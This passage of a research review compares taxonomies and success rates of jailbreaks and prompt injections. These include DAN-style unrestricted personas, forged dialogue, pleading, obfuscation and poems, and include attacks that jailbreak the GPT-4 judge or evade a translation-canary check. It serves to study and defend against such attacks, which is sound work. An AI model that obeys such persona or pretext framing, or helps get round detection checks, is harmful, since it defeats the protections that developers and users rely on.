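This matters for instruction repetition, whose success rate rose significantly after the correction. Rao and colleagues attribute the rise to discrepancies between the manual and automatic evaluations. They may be partly right. When pleading makes a classifier return the wrong label, the output still looks ordinary, and a human could catch an error that GPT-4 missed. But the formula raises any success rate that starts near zero. With a true-positive rate of 0.7, a technique that never worked, and that GPT-4 correctly scored at 0%, would be corrected to 30%. The increase is therefore not evidence that pleading works.

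### When the attack reaches the judge

Rao and colleagues also noticed that the attacks occasionally jailbroke GPT-4 while it was acting as the judge, especially attacks that used cognitive hacking. To decide whether a model had kept to its task, GPT-4 had to read the attack in the same stretch of text as the researchers' instructions, which is the weakness that the attacks exploit.

Rao and colleagues call the wider difficulty of judging outputs the "jailbreak paradox." Model outputs vary too much for simple programs to judge reliably, so researchers use a capable model instead. But a model capable enough to understand the outputs is also good at following instructions, including the attacker's. Rao and colleagues extend the paradox to people, citing the annotators' kappa of 0.6, but this is less convincing. The annotators disagreed because some outputs were hard to classify, and there is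 no sign that an attack persuaded any of them to give a wrong answer.

The judge's errors were concentrated in cognitive hacking, the technique it ranked first. Random errors would have mattered less to the comparison between techniques because they would have affected every technique alike. The errors could have raised or lowered cognitive hacking's score, since a misled judge might count a failed attack as a success or a successful one as a failure. However, the malicious action test, which didn't depend on GPT-4 being hard to mislead, also ranked cognitive hacking first on gpt-3.5-turbo, so the high ranking isn't just a result of the judge's errors.

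Rao and colleagues also explored a way to detect attacks without a judge. In a translation application, the developer adds a sentence after the user's text and checks whether its known translation appears in the output. If an attack has diverted the model, the added sentence will often come out in the wrong language too. They tried this by hand on one model, text-davinci-003, and soon found a way to evade it. A user could ask for one particular sentence in Hindi, and the model would produce it while still translating the developer's sentence into Spanish. The attacks they tried from users who didn't know about the check were all direct instructions, so they didn't test it against attacks that use an invented situation or a disguised task.

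## What later studies found when they reused the categories

Rao and colleagues concluded that cognitive hacking was both the most successful kind of jailbreak and the most common in actual use. Later studies have produced better evidence on both points. They have also sorted the same attacks by different criteria, which split the pragmatic class across more than one category.

### How common role-play is

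The claim about frequency rests on the Reddit posts from March 2023 and on 29,375 comments that Rao and colleagues collected from 18 YouTube videos. One of the four search phrases they used to find the videos was "dan gpt," so the comments were bound to mention DAN often. The five terms they counted on Reddit were DAN, JIM, "jailbreak," "prompt injection" and "prompt leakage." The first two look like persona names, and the others are general words for the activity or one of its goals. None would identify a user who pleaded with a model, encoded a request or disguised a task, so the counts couldn't have shown that another technique was more common than cognitive hacking.

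A better test is to let people attack a model however they like and then label what they did. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2025) did this with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model the university had trained on Italian and English text. Their tasks were to draw out biased statements, private data or harmful instructions, or to get around rules in the developer prompt, such as an order to keep a certain word secret.

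The team labelled 1,364 conversations, which averaged about three attacking messages each. Role-play or a fictional setting appeared in 696 of them, or 51%. The students' most common character was an unrestricted AI like DAN, which they used 240 times. These results support Rao and colleagues' claim, at least for amateurs attacking a chatbot.

Personas, fictions and other invented situations are less common in attacks on applications that handle email, web pages or code. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 prompt injections from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them by how the attacker built the text. Only 13.6% of the templates from published benchmarks use an invented situation, and a single benchmark, BrowseSafe, supplies more than four-fifths of those. The share falls to 4.3% in a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past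 the defences of a simulated email assistant. About 60% of the attacks in that sample used some form of persuasion, such as a claim to authority or a plausible pretext.

This difference makes sense because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to send emails. The attacker therefore doesn't need a story in which the rules no longer apply, and only has to make the request look as though it came from someone entitled to make it.

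The corpus understates role-play because Damianakis and Psounis left out collections of pure jailbreaks, which would contain most prompts related to DAN. It also includes attacks whether or not they worked, and fewer than 2% of the distinct LLMail-Inject entries achieved their goal. But invented situations were also uncommon in disclosed attacks on real products, appearing in only two of thirteen incidents from 2024 to 2026. Cognitive hacking was probably the favourite technique of people talking to ChatGPT in early 2023, which is a much narrower claim than the original one.

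### How other schemes divide the pragmatic class

Sorokoletova and colleagues sorted 50 techniques into seven families by how they think each one gets past a model's safeguards. They kept the names of several of Rao et al.'s sub-types but split the pragmatic ones across different families. They put cognitive hacking in a family of impersonation and fictional scenarios, and listed instruction repetition as one of six kinds of persuasion. They placed indirect task deflection under "cognitive overload," a family of attacks that distract the model from its safety rules. They grouped text completion as instruction, which Rao et al. class as morpho-syntactic, with attacks that give a model conflicting goals.

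These families rest on theories about the model that the team didn't test. For instance, the team's example of indirect task deflection is a one-line request to display the developer prompt in a particular data format, which seems unlikely to overload the model.

PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis' taxonomy, starts from the text instead. It asks which part the attacker changed while the underlying request stayed the same, and it has six classes:

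- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself.
- **Structural spoofing** changes where the text appears to come from.
- **Obfuscation** changes how easily a filter can read the text.
- **Social engineering** changes the reason for complying.
- **Scenario framing** changes the situation in which the model acts.
- **Output coercion** changes the form that the reply must take.

Under the written rules for doubtful cases, an attack counts as scenario framing if it gives the model a persona and as social engineering if the attacker claims to be somebody's boss.

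PIAtlas's rules split the pragmatic class, and even one of its sub-types, across several categories. Of the attacks Rao and colleagues printed, the uncensored AI character counts as scenario framing, and the pleading with a hate-speech classifier counts as social engineering. Asking for code in place of an explanation is probably instruction manipulation, since PIAtlas puts "proxy requests" there. The original paper labels the summarisation attacks cognitive hacking, but their sham apology counts as structural spoofing, which includes faking the assistant's earlier replies and counterfeiting system messages.

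If the sham apology was in one of the two or so texts behind cognitive hacking's near-perfect score on gpt-3.5-turbo in the original study, part of that success was due to forged dialogue rather than role-play. The Minerva data also weakly suggest that forged dialogue is effective. Sorokoletova and colleagues use "prefix injection" for text that a model takes to be part of its own conversation history, and also for orders to begin the reply with a set phrase. Prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations where students used it, about twice the rate for impersonation. Because the category covers both techniques, this figure doesn't separate their effects.

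PIAtlas also merges attacks that Rao and colleagues separate, so the two schemes differ in more than how finely they divide pragmatic attacks. Its obfuscation class includes both Base64, which Rao and colleagues call orthographic, and computer-generated suffixes, which they call lexical. Its class for the instruction itself includes both plain orders and disguised tasks. The categories don't line up because Rao and colleagues classify attacks by the level of language they exploit, while PIAtlas classifies them by what the attacker altered.

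Damianakis and Psounis also treat their six classes as flexible. They accept that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged, though this would lose the distinction between giving the model a reason to comply and changing the situation. The merged class would be much like Rao et al.'s pragmatic class without the disguised tasks.

However, the broad label is a drawback for a developer defending an application. Clearly marking the source of each piece of text can counter forged dialogue, but it doesn't help against pleading, which involves no forgery. A developer who knows only that an attack is "pragmatic" therefore doesn't know which defence to try, whereas PIAtlas names a different kind of defence for each class.

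Damianakis and Psounis compared their taxonomy, PIAtlas, with 44 earlier ones and count Rao et al.'s among the four closest to it. They credit it with deriving its categories from a stated model and allowing several labels per attack, but note that it doesn't cover agents (models that act through tools). They also say it mixes in the attacker's goal, which is a little harsh, since the original paper puts intent on a separate axis. Of the 1,488 categories in the 44 taxonomies, 779 fit at least one PIAtlas class, and the rest describe something else, such as the goal or the means of delivery.

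The same study offers some support for giving an attack more than one label, since the median benchmark template falls into two PIAtlas classes. That support is limited because 99% of the templates carry the instruction manipulation label. Nearly every injection contains an instruction, and the rules give even a plain command that label. A typical attack is therefore an instruction plus one other technique, and 38.3% of the templates fall into a single class.

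To check how consistently PIAtlas's labels apply, the study's first author labelled 300 attacks without seeing the language model's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes. Agreement was lower on the finer techniques, where only 56% of the attacks received exactly the same set of labels. The first author also helped write the rules, so an outsider might agree with the model less often.

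### Success rates against Minerva

The students succeeded in 185 of their 1,364 conversations, or 13.6%. Most conversations that used a technique mixed more than one, and on average they fell into nearly two families each, so a direct comparison between families is partly a comparison of the same conversations. The last column below avoids this problem. It gives the success rate for conversations that used some technique but none from the family in question. (These rates are calculations from the published totals.)

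| Family | What it includes from Rao et al. | Conversations | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Cognitive hacking | 696 | 15.1% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Instruction repetition | 250 | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Cognitive overload | Indirect task deflection | 289 | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Goal conflict | Text completion as instruction | 624 | 11.9% | 16.5% |
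| Encoding and obfuscation | Orthographic and lexical techniques | 139 | 9.4% | 14.8% |

Students who asked directly, without using a technique, succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%). Those who used a technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Techniques therefore probably helped, but it is much less clear that the choice of technique mattered. Persuasion succeeded about as often as the alternatives, and impersonation's two-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

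Even the gap of nearly six points between impersonation and encoding could be due to chance. It is about 1.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and statisticians usually look for a ratio of about 2. If the two families were equally effective, a gap this large would appear about one time in thirteen. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the 1,364 "conversations" as independent when the same 48 people wrote all of them and they are branches, some of which presumably share an opening.

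The tasks also varied in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time when the goal was to break an arbitrary restriction in the developer prompt, so any technique they favoured on that task will look more effective than it is.

DAN did well on other tasks, succeeding in 7 of 22 attempts (32%), though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 53%. Sorokoletova and colleagues describe it as a fictional frame combined with conflicting goals, which is close to the older description of it as cognitive hacking plus instructions.

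The project page for *Guarding the Guardrails* has another version of the results, with 195 successes in 1,398 conversations. In that version, persuasion ranks above impersonation, at 17.1% against 14.3%. The smaller total of 1,364 dialogues is probably the better one, since the July 2026 version of *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) still gives that figure. But the order of the two families means very little if a slightly different count of the same challenge can reverse it.

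These results show no gap like the original one between cognitive hacking and indirect task deflection on gpt-3.5-turbo. They don't refute the earlier figures, because the families are broader than the sub-types and the model is different, but they suggest that those figures depended heavily on the particular texts and model used.

### Newer models and defences

Minerva is a small research model, and the leading commercial models are harder to break. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign against two of them, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models checked the results. The most effective attack succeeded 11.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against the other model, so any role-play or persuasion techniques in the campaign did no better. According to AI4I, the models' remaining weakness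 is against attackers who adjust their approach in response to the model's replies.

Verse has produced much higher success rates. The Decoder's *Roses are red, violets are blue, if you phrase it as poem* reports that Italian researchers wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, which succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 leading models. Rao and colleagues list poems as both orthographic and pragmatic, so this result could count for either class. Sorokoletova and colleagues treat poetic rewording as a form of encoding and obfuscation, the family with the lowest success rate against Minerva. The two experiments used different models and requests, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust a single success rate for a whole family, because the average can be low when testers leave out the most effective technique.

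A high success rate against an unprotected model may also overstate the danger to a real application, because filters can stop nearly all jailbreaks of some kinds. Handwritten jailbreaks that people share tend to resemble one another, which makes copies of DAN an obvious target for a filter. A newly invented situation with none of the familiar phrases would be harder to catch.

The categories may help with detection. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them unaided and 78.0% when the prompt included the taxonomy. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 attacks it had previously missed but missed 2 it had previously recognised, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that labelled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored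 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise jailbreaks, or it may only have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation as one. A test on harmless conversations, including innocent role-play, would distinguish the two.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it identified only 26% of the correct families on average, compared with 22% without it. Its task was harder than labelling, because it had to pick out the techniques that were about to make the model comply, not just notice that a text contained, for example, a persona.

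Some researchers have looked for that answer in models' internal representations. In an early attempt, Rao and colleagues compared FLAN-T5-XXL's representations of real attacks with those of harmless texts in similar wording. The two sets formed separate groups in hate-speech classification but overlapped considerably in summarisation. Even where the groups were separate, the representations didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

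Later work used probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Probes can do this, but they often fail on types of attack they weren't trained on, which suggests that different techniques exploit different features of a prompt. If all pragmatic techniques worked the same way, a probe trained on role-play should also do reasonably well on pleading. These results are evidence against a shared mechanism, but they don't rule it out because they concern individual attack methods rather than Rao et al.'s classes.

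Damianakis and Psounis found a similar problem in the attack texts. They had a program group the benchmark templates by similarity, without labels. Within one benchmark, two templates built with the same techniques were in the same group 98% of the time, against 39% for templates built differently. Across benchmarks, templates built with the same techniques were grouped together only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for pairs picked at random. The groups reflected each benchmark's writing style more than the technique, so a filter trained on one collection of role-play attacks may learn its writers' phrasing and miss the same technique worded differently.
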